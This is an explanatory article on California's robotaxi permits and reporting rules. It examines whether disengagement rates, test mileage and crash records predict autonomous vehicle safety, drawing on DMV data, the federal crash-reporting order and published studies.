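# Disengagement rates and mileage records as predictors of autonomous vehicle safety

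## Robotaxis, their permits and the records they leave

A robotaxi is a driverless taxi that passengers book through an app. Some models have no steering wheel. Waymo, which started in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By November 2026 it operated in 15 US cities, and several rivals were carrying passengers or preparing to.

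People have used three kinds of record to argue about whether these cars are safe. Companies testing in California had to count disengagements, which are switches from autonomous to manual driving because the technology failed or the person at the wheel took over for safety. Companies also counted miles and cited how many they had driven without a serious crash. Once fleets had driven far enough, researchers divided crashes by miles and compared the result with a human benchmark, an estimate of how often human drivers crash on comparable roads. Each record is produced under a particular permit or legal order, and each omits much of the driving.

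### Levels, domains and the people involved

SAE International, an engineering society that writes standards for the vehicle industry, classifies driving automation by level. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, uses the same levels and defines them in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). A Level 2 system can control both steering and speed in some circumstances, but the driver must stay fully engaged. A Level 3 system does all the driving in some circumstances, but the driver must be ready to take over when the system signals. A Level 4 system also does all the driving in some circumstances, and nobody has to be ready to take over.

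Waymo's cars are Level 4. The systems that ordinary buyers can get, such as Ford's BlueCruise, are mostly Level 2, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. Level 5, driving anywhere in any conditions, does not yet exist. The levels describe who has to notice trouble, not how skilled the system is. A Level 2 car may go a very long way without its driver touching anything and still be Level 2, because the driver is supposed to be watching throughout.

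The "certain circumstances" of Level 4 are the system's operating domain, meaning the roads, areas, speeds, hours and weather its makers designed it to drive in. Standards documents call this the "operational design domain", or ODD. In California the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) publishes the domain it has approved for each company, and these domains differ widely. Under the lists that the California DMV (2026) updated in the autumn, Mercedes-Benz may run its system on certain freeways in daytime at up to 40 mph, but not in heavy fog, in snowstorms or on flooded highways. Nuro may deploy in two counties south of San Francisco, at 25 to 35 mph, in rain no worse than light. Waymo's entry in the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025) already covered all hours, all speeds and all rain and fog across named parts of the Bay Area and Los Angeles. Applying a crash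 rate from one of these domains to another requires further argument.

People still oversee autonomous vehicles, either from the driver's seat or remotely. A test driver, whom many sources call a "safety driver", is a trained person who sits at the wheel of a test vehicle and must be ready to take over. The Robot Report noted in 2019 that California asked test drivers to complete a training programme and keep a clean driving record. A DMV spokesperson told Techwire in 2020 that manufacturers must remotely monitor their driverless test cars. This work includes remote assistance, in which a person advises the car or confirms its planned action while the car continues to steer itself. Remote assistance does not count as a disengagement because the car has not switched to manual driving.

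### California's permits, stage by stage

The DMV issues permits for self-driving cars on public roads in three stages. A company first tests with a test driver aboard, which it may do anywhere in the state. It then tests with nobody at the wheel, but only in the places, hours and weather listed in its permit. The third stage is commercial deployment.

The rules in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) require companies to go through the stages in that order and, for ordinary cars, to complete 50,000 test miles in each of the two testing phases. Companies must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the hardware, software and operations are safe. The law firm Covington puts the total at 100,000 miles or more before driverless commercial service, and notes that the DMV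 must find no "unreasonable risk", a phrase the regulations don't define. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars averaged 3.9 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the vehicle) a week in the second quarter of 2026, a pace at which the fleet covers 50,000 miles in a little over two hours.

To carry the public, a company needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger carriers, as well as a DMV permit. The CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* distinguishes pilot programmes, in which rides must be free, from deployment programmes, in which the company may charge. Both have "drivered" and "driverless" versions, and each version requires the matching DMV permit first.

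Both agencies approved Waymo's latest expansion. The DMV had already approved driverless deployment in more of Northern and Southern California when Waymo asked the CPUC in January 2026 to accept an updated passenger safety plan. Waymo later added material on unaccompanied minors and on riders' safety during disruptions. The CPUC's approval letter (2026) took effect on 14 August. It allowed Waymo to sell driverless rides in 18 counties, according to Electrek (2026).

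| DMV stage | At the wheel | CPUC permit to carry passengers | Fares | Records before the 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Test driver | Drivered pilot | No | DMV: disengagements, test miles, crashes. CPUC: quarterly reports on any passenger service |
| Driverless testing | Nobody | Driverless pilot | No | DMV: disengagements, test miles, crashes. CPUC: quarterly miles |
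| Deployment | Nobody, or a driver | Driverless or drivered deployment | Yes | DMV: crashes. CPUC: quarterly miles, trips and crashes |

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, a 2024 paper by Chen and Shladover of Berkeley, describes the California DMV's testing reports as surrogate assessments of safety. It notes that companies stopped reporting disengagements and mileage to the DMV once they reached deployment. The DMV confirms in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) that companies must report disengagements under testing permits, with or without a driver, but not under deployment permits. The reports also exclude testing in simulation, on private roads and in other states.

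So a company's commercial driverless miles never appear in its disengagement reports. All the permit holders together logged a little over 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025. Waymo's driverless fleet, counted across the whole country, was covering that distance in under three weeks by the following spring. Anyone who quotes a Waymo disengagement rate for 2025 is describing its test cars, and none of the driverless rides it sold that year. (The 2026 rules replace disengagement reports with other measures and ask for miles at deployment too.)

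### Crash reports and the federal order

Crash reports are the only records required at every stage. Since 2014 California has required companies testing on public roads to report any crash that causes death, injury or any property damage. National reporting began in 2021, when NHTSA issued its Standing General Order, which applies to the manufacturers and operators on an attached list. NHTSA does not license self-driving cars, but it uses the order to look for safety defects, which can lead to recalls.

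The current version took effect on 16 June 2025. It treats Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving systems and asks more of them than of Level 2. A company must report a crash within five days of learning of it if

- someone died or went to hospital,
- a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user,
- an airbag deployed, or
- a vehicle needed towing (for automated driving systems only).

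Companies must include less serious crashes of automated driving systems in monthly reports if they expect the property damage to exceed $1,000. They must also include crashes with less damage if their vehicle was the only one involved or if it struck another vehicle or an object. They don't have to file monthly reports for Level 2 systems.

A crash counts if the system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before it began. This rule prevents a crash from being recorded as manual just because a test driver took the wheel a moment before impact. Collisions between other road users also count if the automated car contributed to them, for instance by braking. Companies that fail to report as required face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

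As Chen and Shladover observe, the order does not require companies to report mileage, so its data give the number of crashes but not the crash rate. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep some fields confidential, including whether the vehicle was inside its operating domain when it crashed. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether a fleet does worse at the edges of its domain.

Outside California, the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate generally comes from the company. When IIHS researchers analyzed crash reports from 2021 to 2024, they could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company had volunteered its driverless mileage. Tesla has since begun to publish weekly figures, while Waymo publishes its own about three months after each quarter ends, according to Lambert. A robotaxi crash rate therefore usually combines crashes that companies must report by law with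 mileage they disclose voluntarily.

### The operators in late 2026

- Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, operates in 15 US cities. The DMV barred it from California's freeways on 11 November, and Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that it has restricted freeway driving in its other markets too.
- Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that once competed with Waymo in San Francisco, is gone from the DMV's lists, and the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* marks all its permits as suspended.
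- Uber gave up its own self-driving programme after a fatal crash in Arizona, as Maxwell (2026), in *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area*, recalls. It now works with Nuro and the carmaker Lucid, and GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026) gives early 2027 for their public launch.
- Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds a car without a steering wheel. Hall (2026), in *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica*, lists paid rides in Las Vegas, an early-rider programme in San Francisco and rides for employees, family and friends in Los Angeles.
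- Tesla runs cars with no monitor aboard in Austin, but in California its only DMV permit is for testing with a driver.
- Nuro began with small delivery robots and now supplies the driving system for Uber's robotaxi, which it started testing without a driver in the Bay Area in November.
- Baidu, the Chinese search company, runs robotaxis mainly in China. Its US arm, Apollo Autonomous Driving USA, held California permits in March 2025 but is absent from the autumn 2026 lists, where a company named AutoMo USA has a driverless permit for the same districts, hours and speeds.

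Tesla sells rides in the Bay Area under the name "Robotaxi", with a human in the driver's seat. A CPUC official said in March that "Tesla is not operating an autonomous vehicle service", and Electrek reports that the company holds the same charter-party carrier permit as a limousine firm. That permit does not require the quarterly reports that Waymo and Zoox must file with the CPUC, so Tesla's service can leave much less evidence than theirs, though it looks similar to customers.

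### What it means for a record to predict

A record predicts later behaviour if someone who knew only the record would have forecast that behaviour better than someone who hadn't seen it. The forecast has to use only what was known at the time, because after an accident everybody knows which line to read and almost any record seems to have predicted it. The comparison with an uninformed forecaster is needed because a figure can be accurate and still not help distinguish a fleet that will do well from one that won't.

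"Later behaviour" could mean three different things, and a record that is good for one may be useless for another.

The easiest forecast is the average crash rate over the next few million miles in the same city, on the same streets, and at the same hours and in the same weather, since the record comes from those conditions. The forecast can still be wrong, because companies keep changing the software and a small fleet may have been lucky.

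The next quantity to predict is the average crash rate under new conditions, such as another city, a freeway or snow. The fleet has done none of the driving in which the relevant failures could have occurred, so the forecaster has to assume that its skill carries over. California's regulators do not accept that assumption automatically. According to Covington, a company must get its permit modified to make any of seven kinds of change, even to the days on which it operates, and this brings further mileage and safety-case requirements.

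The hardest thing to predict is how a car will behave in one rare situation, and an average crash rate is a poor guide to it. Suppose a hypothetical fleet has two crashes per million miles. Once per million miles it meets a certain kind of road closure, and it always drives into the closure, hitting something one time in ten. Closures then account for 0.1 of the two crashes per million miles. After ten million miles, the fleet has driven into all ten closures it met, but only perhaps one of its roughly twenty crash reports involves a closure.

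A similar failure led to the November 2026 order. Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and the DMV cited "recurring incursions" into such zones. Waymo told Paoletto that the episode involved no collision or injury. By that account, the company had no crash to report under the federal order, which defines a crash as a physical impact.

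## How disengagement reports are made and what the rates measure

California collected disengagement reports from 2014 until April 2026. A takeover on a public road appeared in these public reports only if the company testing the car decided that it met the state's definition of a disengagement.

### From the takeover to the published table

The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) counts a switch out of self-driving as a disengagement on either of two conditions. The first is a detected fault in the technology, and the second is that the test driver has to "take immediate manual control" to keep the car safe. For a driverless car, the second condition is that the safety of the car, its occupants or the public requires the deactivation.

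Switching the system off to go to lunch fits neither case, as the DMV intended. WonderHowTo's *2016 Disengagement Reports Show Waymo Absolutely Crushing the Competition* quotes Waymo as saying that the DMV chose the wording to keep manufacturers from reporting "each common or routine disengagement". The DMV gave companies no test for deciding which takeovers to leave out.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of self-driving cars, describes a hard case on his blog, Safe Autonomy. A test car is about to pass a pedestrian, the gap looks small, and the test driver takes the wheel without anyone being hurt. What the company does next determines whether the public learns of the event.

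Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, explains in Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) that companies train test drivers to take over if they feel at all uncomfortable, so many takeovers turn out to have been unnecessary. The software can also disengage on its own. It runs self-tests constantly, and during testing a failed self-test may make the car return control to the driver as a precaution, even if the fault would have caused no trouble.

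Some companies then replay the event in a simulator to see what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over. According to Templeton, the simulation may show that the driver had no need to intervene, or that another road user caused the problem. It may also show that the car would have done something undesirable but harmless, something dangerous that would not have caused a crash, such as drifting out of its lane with nobody alongside, or that it would have hit something. These findings are estimates because the simulator has to assume how other road users, such as pedestrians, would have reacted if the car had kept going.

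Koopman would leave a takeover out of the report if simulation shows that the car would otherwise have missed a pedestrian by ten or twenty feet, but thinks a one-inch miss should count. A company that reports only simulated collisions would leave out both. The definition of a disengagement doesn't settle which of these takeovers to report, since it gives no distance and does not mention simulation.

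If the company decided to report the takeover, it recorded the type of road, whether a driver was aboard, who or what ended autonomous mode, and the cause, in language a non-technical reader could follow. It also reported each vehicle's monthly autonomous miles. After a company's first report, each one covered December to November and was due on 1 January, and the DMV then published all the reports. Crowe (2021), in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, notes that the reports for 2020 were the first in which the DMV showed who initiated each disengagement and where.

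Companies did not have to list the takeovers they had left out. They had to report the road type for each disengagement but not the miles driven on each type, so outsiders could not calculate separate rates for freeways and city streets.

Disengagements in driverless testing are rarer and different in kind. According to Templeton's *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* (2022), they could only be stop orders from a remote centre or failure notices from the software. Cruise reported none in 6,400 driverless miles in 2021. Pony.ai, another developer, reported one, which involved a minor single-car crash, and the company lost its permit. Driverless miles were a small part of the total for most of the period. Of the 4,498,066 test miles reported in the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), 552,895 were driverless.

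### What miles per disengagement can mean

Suppose a driver or the software ends autonomous mode *T* times in *M* test miles. The company reports a share *r* of these events, and a share *c* of all *T* events would have led to a crash if the car had carried on. The published figure, miles per disengagement, is *M*/(*rT*). Miles per prevented crash, *M*/(*cT*), would be more useful for deciding whether to remove the driver. Multiplying the published figure by *r*/*c* would give this number, but outsiders don't know *r* or *c*.

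The published figure still helps in one case, when a company reports every takeover that prevented a crash. Then *c* can't be larger than *r*, and the car would go at least the published distance between such crashes. Templeton reasoned roughly this way in 2022. He estimated that human drivers have about one minor knock every 100,000 miles and one police-reported crash every 500,000, compared these with Cruise's reported 40,000 or so miles per disengagement, and judged that several teams were close enough to deploy. He also guessed that Cruise's true safety incidents were much rarer than its disengagements, because otherwise it would be unlikely to open a driverless service, but the report could not confirm this. The bound on *c* also assumes that the simulator never shows a miss where there would have been a crash. Crashes that the test driver failed to prevent have to be added from the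 crash reports.

### The last set of reports

The final reports cover December 2024 to November 2025. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* gives the totals for three companies, which together drove about half of the state's 9 million test miles. The intervals in the last column are calculated from those totals.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | 95% interval |
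|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | 39,300 to 99,300 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | 16,600 to 22,400 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | 570 to 735 |

The intervals in the table account for chance variation in the number of disengagements. If disengagements are independent and occur at a steady underlying rate, the count over a fixed distance follows a Poisson distribution, and a count of *n* typically differs from its expected value by about √*n*. Zoox's 20 disengagements could easily have been 16 or 24. The exact 95% limits for a count of 20 are 12.2 and 30.9, and dividing Zoox's miles by each limit gives the interval in the table. The limits for Waymo's 174 are 149 and 202, which are proportionally much closer together. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger for all three companies, since one software fault can cause a run of disengagements.

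Luck doesn't explain Zoox's lead. Its figure is 3.2 times Waymo's, and the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 2 to 5. But the lead could come entirely from counting. Imagine that drivers at both companies take over once every 5,000 miles, that Waymo reports one takeover in four and that Zoox reports one in twelve. The published figures would then be 20,000 and 60,000 miles, close to the real ones, for two fleets whose drivers step in equally often. (These shares are invented. The real ones are not public.)

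The two companies' test miles also cover different kinds of driving. The table excludes Waymo's commercial rides, so Waymo's figure covers only driving that the company still had some reason to test. Zoox was still at the testing stage, so its figure includes routine miles as well. The table also doesn't show how serious each event would have been without the disengagement. Twenty disengagements that prevented collisions would be worse than 174 prompted only by unease. The California DMV cautioned in its February 2026 release that it had not designed the reports for comparing companies.

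Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, used the figures to criticize Nuro and its partner Uber, claiming in a headline that Nuro could not go 700 miles without human intervention. But 646 miles is an average, and if disengagements were randomly spaced, about a third of the gaps between them would be longer than 700 miles. The group's stronger evidence is the comparison with the year before, when Nuro had 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles, or one every 2,044 miles. Chance can't explain a threefold change with counts that large. A worse system could explain it, but so could a new vehicle, harder roads or stricter counting. Waymo had offered one of those explanations for a similar fall four years earlier.

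### Waymo and Cruise, 2017 to 2021

| Year to November | Waymo, miles per disengagement | Cruise, miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5,595 | about 1,270 |
| 2018 | 11,017 | 5,205 |
| 2019 | 13,219 | 12,221 |
| 2020 | 29,945 | 28,520 |
| 2021 | about 8,000 | about 41,700 |

Waymo (2019) reported in a blog post that its disengagement rate had halved while its California mileage more than tripled, from 352,000 to 1.2 million miles. Crowe counts 2020 as the sixth straight year of improvement. In 2021, Waymo's miles per disengagement fell by almost three quarters, to about 8,000 according to the market research firm IDTechEx.

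According to Templeton, Waymo attributed the fall to its switch to a new vehicle, the Jaguar I-PACE. He suspected that location also mattered, because Waymo had been moving its testing from Silicon Valley to the much busier streets of San Francisco. IDTechEx also pointed to the city, calling it "a crucible of fire" in comments published in Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *California DMV Stats Reveal Autonomous Driving Safety Efforts*. Waymo (2022) confirms that it introduced the Jaguar in San Francisco in 2021. Templeton points out that the annual rate can't separate the effects of the vehicle and the streets, since both changed together. Waymo's test cars recorded 19,234 miles by this measure in 2025, still well below the 2020 figure, although the company had since begun running a commercial driverless service in San Francisco.

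Cruise's miles per disengagement rose more steeply. Its report for 2017 listed 105 disengagements, and VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports* gives 86 for 2018 and 68 for 2019. Crowe's table lists 27 for 2020. By 2021, two years before the events that ended its service in San Francisco, Cruise was reporting about five times as many miles per disengagement as Waymo.

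Rankings often rested on very few disengagements. In 2020, Waymo finished ahead of Cruise in miles per disengagement, with 21 disengagements to Cruise's 27 over somewhat fewer miles. Chance could easily have reversed that order. AutoX came third with two disengagements in 40,734 miles. Its 95% interval runs from about 5,600 to 168,000 miles per disengagement, so it could have belonged almost anywhere near the top of the table.

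### The case against the rate

The oldest complaint about disengagement reports was that companies had discretion over what to include. Niedermeyer (2018), in *Why Safety Numbers on Driverless Cars Don’t Add Up*, found four takeovers that outsiders had witnessed but that were missing from Cruise's 2017 report. Reuters and Wired reported that on 28 November 2017, one Cruise car stopped behind a taco truck and another behind a bus, each partly blocking the lane, until the test drivers steered around them. A Morgan Stanley research letter described two more long hesitations on 30 November. Niedermeyer thinks Cruise did not count these as failures because the cars' software was still computing what to do. Four more entries would hardly have changed the reported total of 105, but outsiders saw all four on just two days in a full year of testing, so the report may have omitted many others.

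In the version of *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* on his own site, Templeton says that Apple reported every kind of disengagement for the first half of 2018, down to ordinary software warnings, then switched to reporting only significant ones and produced much better numbers. Differences like this must account for some of the spread in Crowe's table for 2020, which runs from half a mile per disengagement for the parts maker Valeo to 29,945 miles for Waymo. Templeton's rule of thumb in 2022 was that companies above about 2,000 miles per disengagement were probably trying to count only true safety events, and that those below might not be.

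Test miles also differ in difficulty. In *Defining Progress in 2020* (Urmson, 2020), Chris Urmson, then head of the self-driving company Aurora, asked whether 100 million miles in a flat, dry and empty place are comparable to 100 miles in a busy city like Pittsburgh. His *Aurora’s 2019 California DMV Disengagement Report* (2020) shows that Aurora's rate barely changed between 2018 and 2019, from 11.5 disengagements per thousand autonomous miles to 10.6, while its cars came to meet about three times as many vehicles per mile and nearly ten times as many pedestrians. If most disengagements come from encounters with other road users, the nearly flat rate per mile hides a large improvement per encounter. The encounter figures are Aurora's own, and the DMV did not collect counts that could check them.

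Disengagement rates also depend on the test driver's judgment and the company's policy. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder, wrote that its drivers sometimes took over as a courtesy to other motorists, or out of caution when the car would have handled the situation. Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken* repeats his comparison with a back-seat passenger who feels the urge to grab the wheel. GM Authority quotes his stronger claim that in a complex enough environment it is "nearly impossible" for even a well-trained human to keep their hands off. Urmson distinguishes "reactionary" takeovers, made because something looked wrong, from "policy" takeovers, which drivers make before any manoeuvre the system has not yet learned. Aurora's drivers used to take over before every unprotected left turn and later stopped. A company can therefore cut its takeovers sharply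 by letting its cars attempt more, and the rate will not show whether it did so too early.

The most serious criticism of disengagement rates is that they give companies an incentive to test less safely or in easier conditions. Koopman points out that a company that tells its drivers to take over early will publish a worse rate than one that tells them to wait, even though it is testing more safely. A company that starts testing in rain will also publish a worse rate. He imagines a driver who lets the car run a red light late at night because the junction is empty and the company wants good numbers. Vogt complained that companies chose easy demonstration routes to keep disengagements down, and the law firm Fenwick, in *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road*, also warned that the measure rewards testing in easier conditions.

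It is hard to say how often anyone gave in to the pressure to improve their reported figures. Koopman is careful not to accuse companies of doing so deliberately, and the red-light example is hypothetical. Vogt was talking mostly about demonstration rides, which may not resemble a company's other testing. Waymo offers some evidence of a company resisting the pressure, since it moved into San Francisco even though this worsened its figure. A start-up whose next round of funding depended on the published table might have chosen differently, and Koopman worries about this sort of company.

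Several of these critics ran companies that the state was measuring, and their opinion of the disengagement rate tended to vary with how well they ranked. After Cruise did well in the reports for 2016, Vogt predicted that it would be "in the number one spot" within the year. He later called for a different measure, but in February 2021 Cruise still advertised its 28,520 miles per disengagement and added that it had passed 60,000 in the second half of 2020. Waymo wrote in 2019 that a lower rate "shows that our cars are getting better", though it also warned that new territory would bring new disengagements. Two years later, when it ranked first, it said that the rate in any year "simply can't be predictive of real world performance". This statement is more persuasive because Waymo had the most to gain by praising the measure. Koopman and Niedermeyer, who had no rate to defend, reached much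 the same conclusion.

### What the reports were good for

Even so, little other data was available for years, and Claims Journal (2020) called the figures the only standardized measure of the technology available to the US public. The mileage reporting requirement and the definition of a disengagement did at least apply to every permit holder. Vogt thought the data "really great" for showing people what was happening on the roads, but he objected to using them to rank companies or to judge whether a car was ready for commercial service.

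A trend within one company is easier to defend than a ranking of companies. VentureBeat reports that Cruise had 43 disengagements in 328,285 miles in the first half of 2019 and 25 in 502,755 miles in the second, so its miles per disengagement rose from 7,635 to 20,110. The change is too large to be due to chance. If Cruise kept its instructions to drivers, its streets and its reporting rule the same throughout the year, its drivers were finding fewer reasons to step in.

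Outsiders have to take those conditions on trust, and over longer periods they become hard to believe. Zoox reported one disengagement every 1,627 miles in 2020 and one every 60,682 in 2025. Its cars may well have improved a great deal. But the 37-fold gain takes it from below Templeton's 2,000-mile line to far above it, so it may also have changed what it counted, as Apple did. The published totals are consistent with either explanation. An audit of the unreported takeovers could have distinguished between them, but the rules did not provide for one in the annual reports.

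According to LegiPlex's summary, a bill in California's 2023–24 session would have required companies to report disengagements after deployment too, starting in July 2025. Deployed cars were still exempt when the DMV abolished the reports in April 2026.

### The rules of April 2026

The California DMV removed disengagement reporting in the new regulations it adopted on 28 April 2026. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The department concluded that many of the takeovers were routine or discretionary, especially with a test driver aboard. It took this argument from the industry, which, during the public consultation, had collectively opposed expanding the reports. Koopman had also recommended ending the reports, but wanted to replace them with measures of how safely companies test.

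Several records take their place. The California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out who owes which:

| Record | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployment | Starts (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 28 April |
| Police notices of traffic violations | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 July |
| Miles | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly | Monthly from 26 August; first quarterly report by 30 September |
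| System failures | Monthly | No | Quarterly, mainly Level 3 | As for miles |
| Immobilizations | No | Monthly | Quarterly, Levels 4 and 5 | As for miles |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | No | 26 August |

A system failure is the closest equivalent to the old disengagement. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines it as a malfunction, including degraded performance, that keeps the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. A company must report each time a test driver takes over in response to a system failure, and can no longer leave out an event because a simulation showed the car narrowly missing a pedestrian or predicted some other safe outcome.

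But the old definition also covered takeovers that safety required even if nothing had failed, and the new one has no equivalent provision. If the sensors and software are all working as designed and the car starts a dangerous lane change, the company has to decide whether that is a malfunction. The list of causes it must choose from includes weather, construction and the actions of other road users, which suggests that the DMV doesn't limit the term to broken parts. Still, the company makes the first judgement, as it did under the old definition.

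Immobilizations are stops by driverless cars that need human help to resolve. Companies must report the time and place of each one, how long the car stood before someone drove it, and how it was moved. They must also report whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, interfered with an emergency scene or stopped on rail tracks, and whether several of the company's cars were stuck within 50 metres of each other, an issue that a power cut in San Francisco had brought to attention. The measure will not count a car that keeps going where it should have stopped, so the three Waymo cars that drove into the closure near Burlingame would not be counted for entering it.

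It also applies only to cars without a driver. Cruise's car had a test driver aboard when it stopped behind the taco truck, so a similar stop could again go unreported if the company maintained, as before, that nothing had malfunctioned.

For hard braking the DMV set a numerical threshold. A test car's braking counts if it

- takes at least 3 metres per second (6.7 mph) off the speed,
- exceeds a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second, and
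- happens in autonomous mode on a road with a posted limit of 35 mph or more.

Braking at exactly 5 metres per second squared for half a second slows a car by only 2.5 metres per second, so the car has to brake slightly harder or longer than that to qualify. This is the state's first measure that a computer can extract from the car's data without anyone judging whether an event was serious. Companies must also report how the system classified whatever it braked for. One option is "no recognized object", which should help to identify cars that brake for nothing.

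The DMV narrowed the threshold after companies commented on its draft. It wanted to avoid filling the reports with harmless or even sensible braking, and it considered unexpected braking more dangerous on faster roads. As a result, the measure leaves out streets with speed limits below 35 mph, where much city driving takes place. It also leaves out braking by the test driver, swerves, and cases where the car should have braked hard but didn't. Companies don't have to report hard braking by deployed robotaxis.

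Police notices come from outside the company. An officer who sees an apparent violation by a car in autonomous mode may issue one, and the company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer asks for priority review. The number of notices will depend on where officers are and whether they choose to issue them, so a city with many notices may just have more police on its streets.

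California's crash reports now follow the federal order, and the state will keep the order's June 2025 requirements even if the federal government withdraws the order. This makes state and federal records consistent, but it leaves out some minor collisions that the old state rule covered, such as a bump from another car that causes less than $1,000 of damage and injures nobody.

Companies must now report miles at every stage, so the DMV can calculate rates for commercial fleets as well as test cars. They report test miles separately for each permit, but the rules still don't require a breakdown by road type or weather, so readers can't tell from the reports how much of the driving behind a rate was on freeways.

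The last disengagement reports cover the period ending 30 November 2025, and the duty to report system failures began on 26 August 2026. Takeovers in the nearly nine months between those dates seem to fall under neither rule.

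## Whether disengagement rates and test miles foretold crashes: studies, Uber and Cruise

California collected both disengagement reports and crash reports for more than eleven years, which gave researchers plenty of data to look for a link between the two. Most of their papers are about how crashes rise with mileage or how disengagement rates change over time. But a regulator deciding whether a company may remove its test drivers needs to know whether companies with fewer disengagements go on to have fewer crashes.

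### Miles and crashes

In *Autonomous Vehicles*, Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016) studied the first reports, which covered September 2014 to November 2015. The companies drove 460,097 autonomous miles and had ten crashes. Google, whose project later became Waymo, accounted for 92% of the miles and nine of the crashes. For each company and month, the researchers compared crashes with miles driven and found a correlation of 0.73, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. For Google alone it was 0.49, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.065), although the researchers call it significant. They then correlated the running totals of crashes and miles and got 0.98.

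In *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, Favarò, Nader and colleagues (2017) used the 26 crash reports available up to March 2017. Their running totals had a correlation of 0.986. They had hoped the curve of total crashes would flatten as past mistakes led to improvements in the technology, but reported that such a plateau was "far from being reached".

These correlations show only that more driving brings more crashes, which would be true of any fleet, safe or dangerous. The figures for running totals are especially uninformative, because two totals that can only rise will nearly always rise together. If a fleet crashes at regular intervals and its crash rate halves midway through its mileage, the correlation between its running totals is still 0.986, the same as in the 2017 paper. The correlation is also 0.986 if the crash rate doubles instead. The missing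 plateau is also uninformative, since the curve flattens only when crashes almost stop.

The crash rates in the two papers are more useful, though they rest on very few crashes. Google had one crash every 47,148 miles in the first period. By March 2017, its converted Lexus cars had averaged 54,153 miles per crash and its own prototype 40,322. Favarò and colleagues also list Delphi at 19,787 miles and Cruise's Chevrolets at 8,447, but each figure comes from a single crash. The two papers differ on whether Delphi's car was in autonomous mode at the time.

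Favarò and colleagues judged that the autonomous vehicle was not at fault in 22 of the 26 crashes. Rear-end collisions made up 62% of the crashes, and in almost all of them another driver hit the test car. The early crash rates therefore depended heavily on how much traffic a company tested in. The cars also had test drivers aboard, who presumably prevented some of the crashes that would have revealed most about the software.

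### Disengagements and crashes

Dixit and colleagues relate that Google reported 69 driver takeovers in its first report and ran each through a simulator. The company found that 13 of these incidents would have ended in a collision without the takeover. The other 56 involved errors such as misreading traffic lights or failing to yield to pedestrians. Google's drivers therefore prevented about one predicted collision every 32,600 miles, somewhat more often than its cars crashed.

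Those 13 predicted collisions are much closer to what a regulator needs than the raw number of disengagements, even though Google chose the cases and ran the simulator itself. The company used the method again in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which covers 6.1 million miles driven in the conditions planned for its driverless service. The paper lists every contact with another road user or object, whether it really happened or the simulator predicted it after a takeover. Its definition of disengagement is broader than California's, so a takeover could be included without meeting the state's safety test. California never asked other companies for such a list.

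Other researchers started from the crashes. Song, Chitturi and Noyce (2021), in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, read the reports of 168 California crashes from 2015 to 2019 in which the car had been driving itself until the collision or until a disengagement just before it. In 41 of these, someone or something had ended autonomous mode during the sequence of events. The researchers matched the 41 cases to the companies' disengagement reports to find the causes:

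| Cause of the disengagement | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Test driver's precaution | 19 |
| Reckless road user | 16 |
| Unwanted movement by the car | 3 |
| Planned as part of a test | 2 |
| Test driver's error | 1 |

They attributed none of the 41 disengagements that came just before crashes to a fault in the car's perception, hardware or software. Yet such faults were the most common explanation for California disengagements overall, the great majority of which were not followed by a crash. The disengagements that preceded crashes therefore differed from most of those in the published counts. Some of the 41 did not appear in the disengagement reports.

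In 28 of the 41 crashes, or 68%, the collision came immediately after the disengagement. Song and colleagues looked only at crashes, so their sample leaves out thousands of disengagements that ended without one. Chen and Shladover nevertheless cite the figure as showing that 68% of disengagements happened when a collision was imminent. According to *Autonomous vehicles' disengagements* (Favarò, Eurich and Nader, 2018), about one in 178 of all disengagements reported from 2014 to 2017 led to a crash. That ratio also depends on reporting, since a company that reported half as many disengagements would double its ratio even if its cars performed the same.

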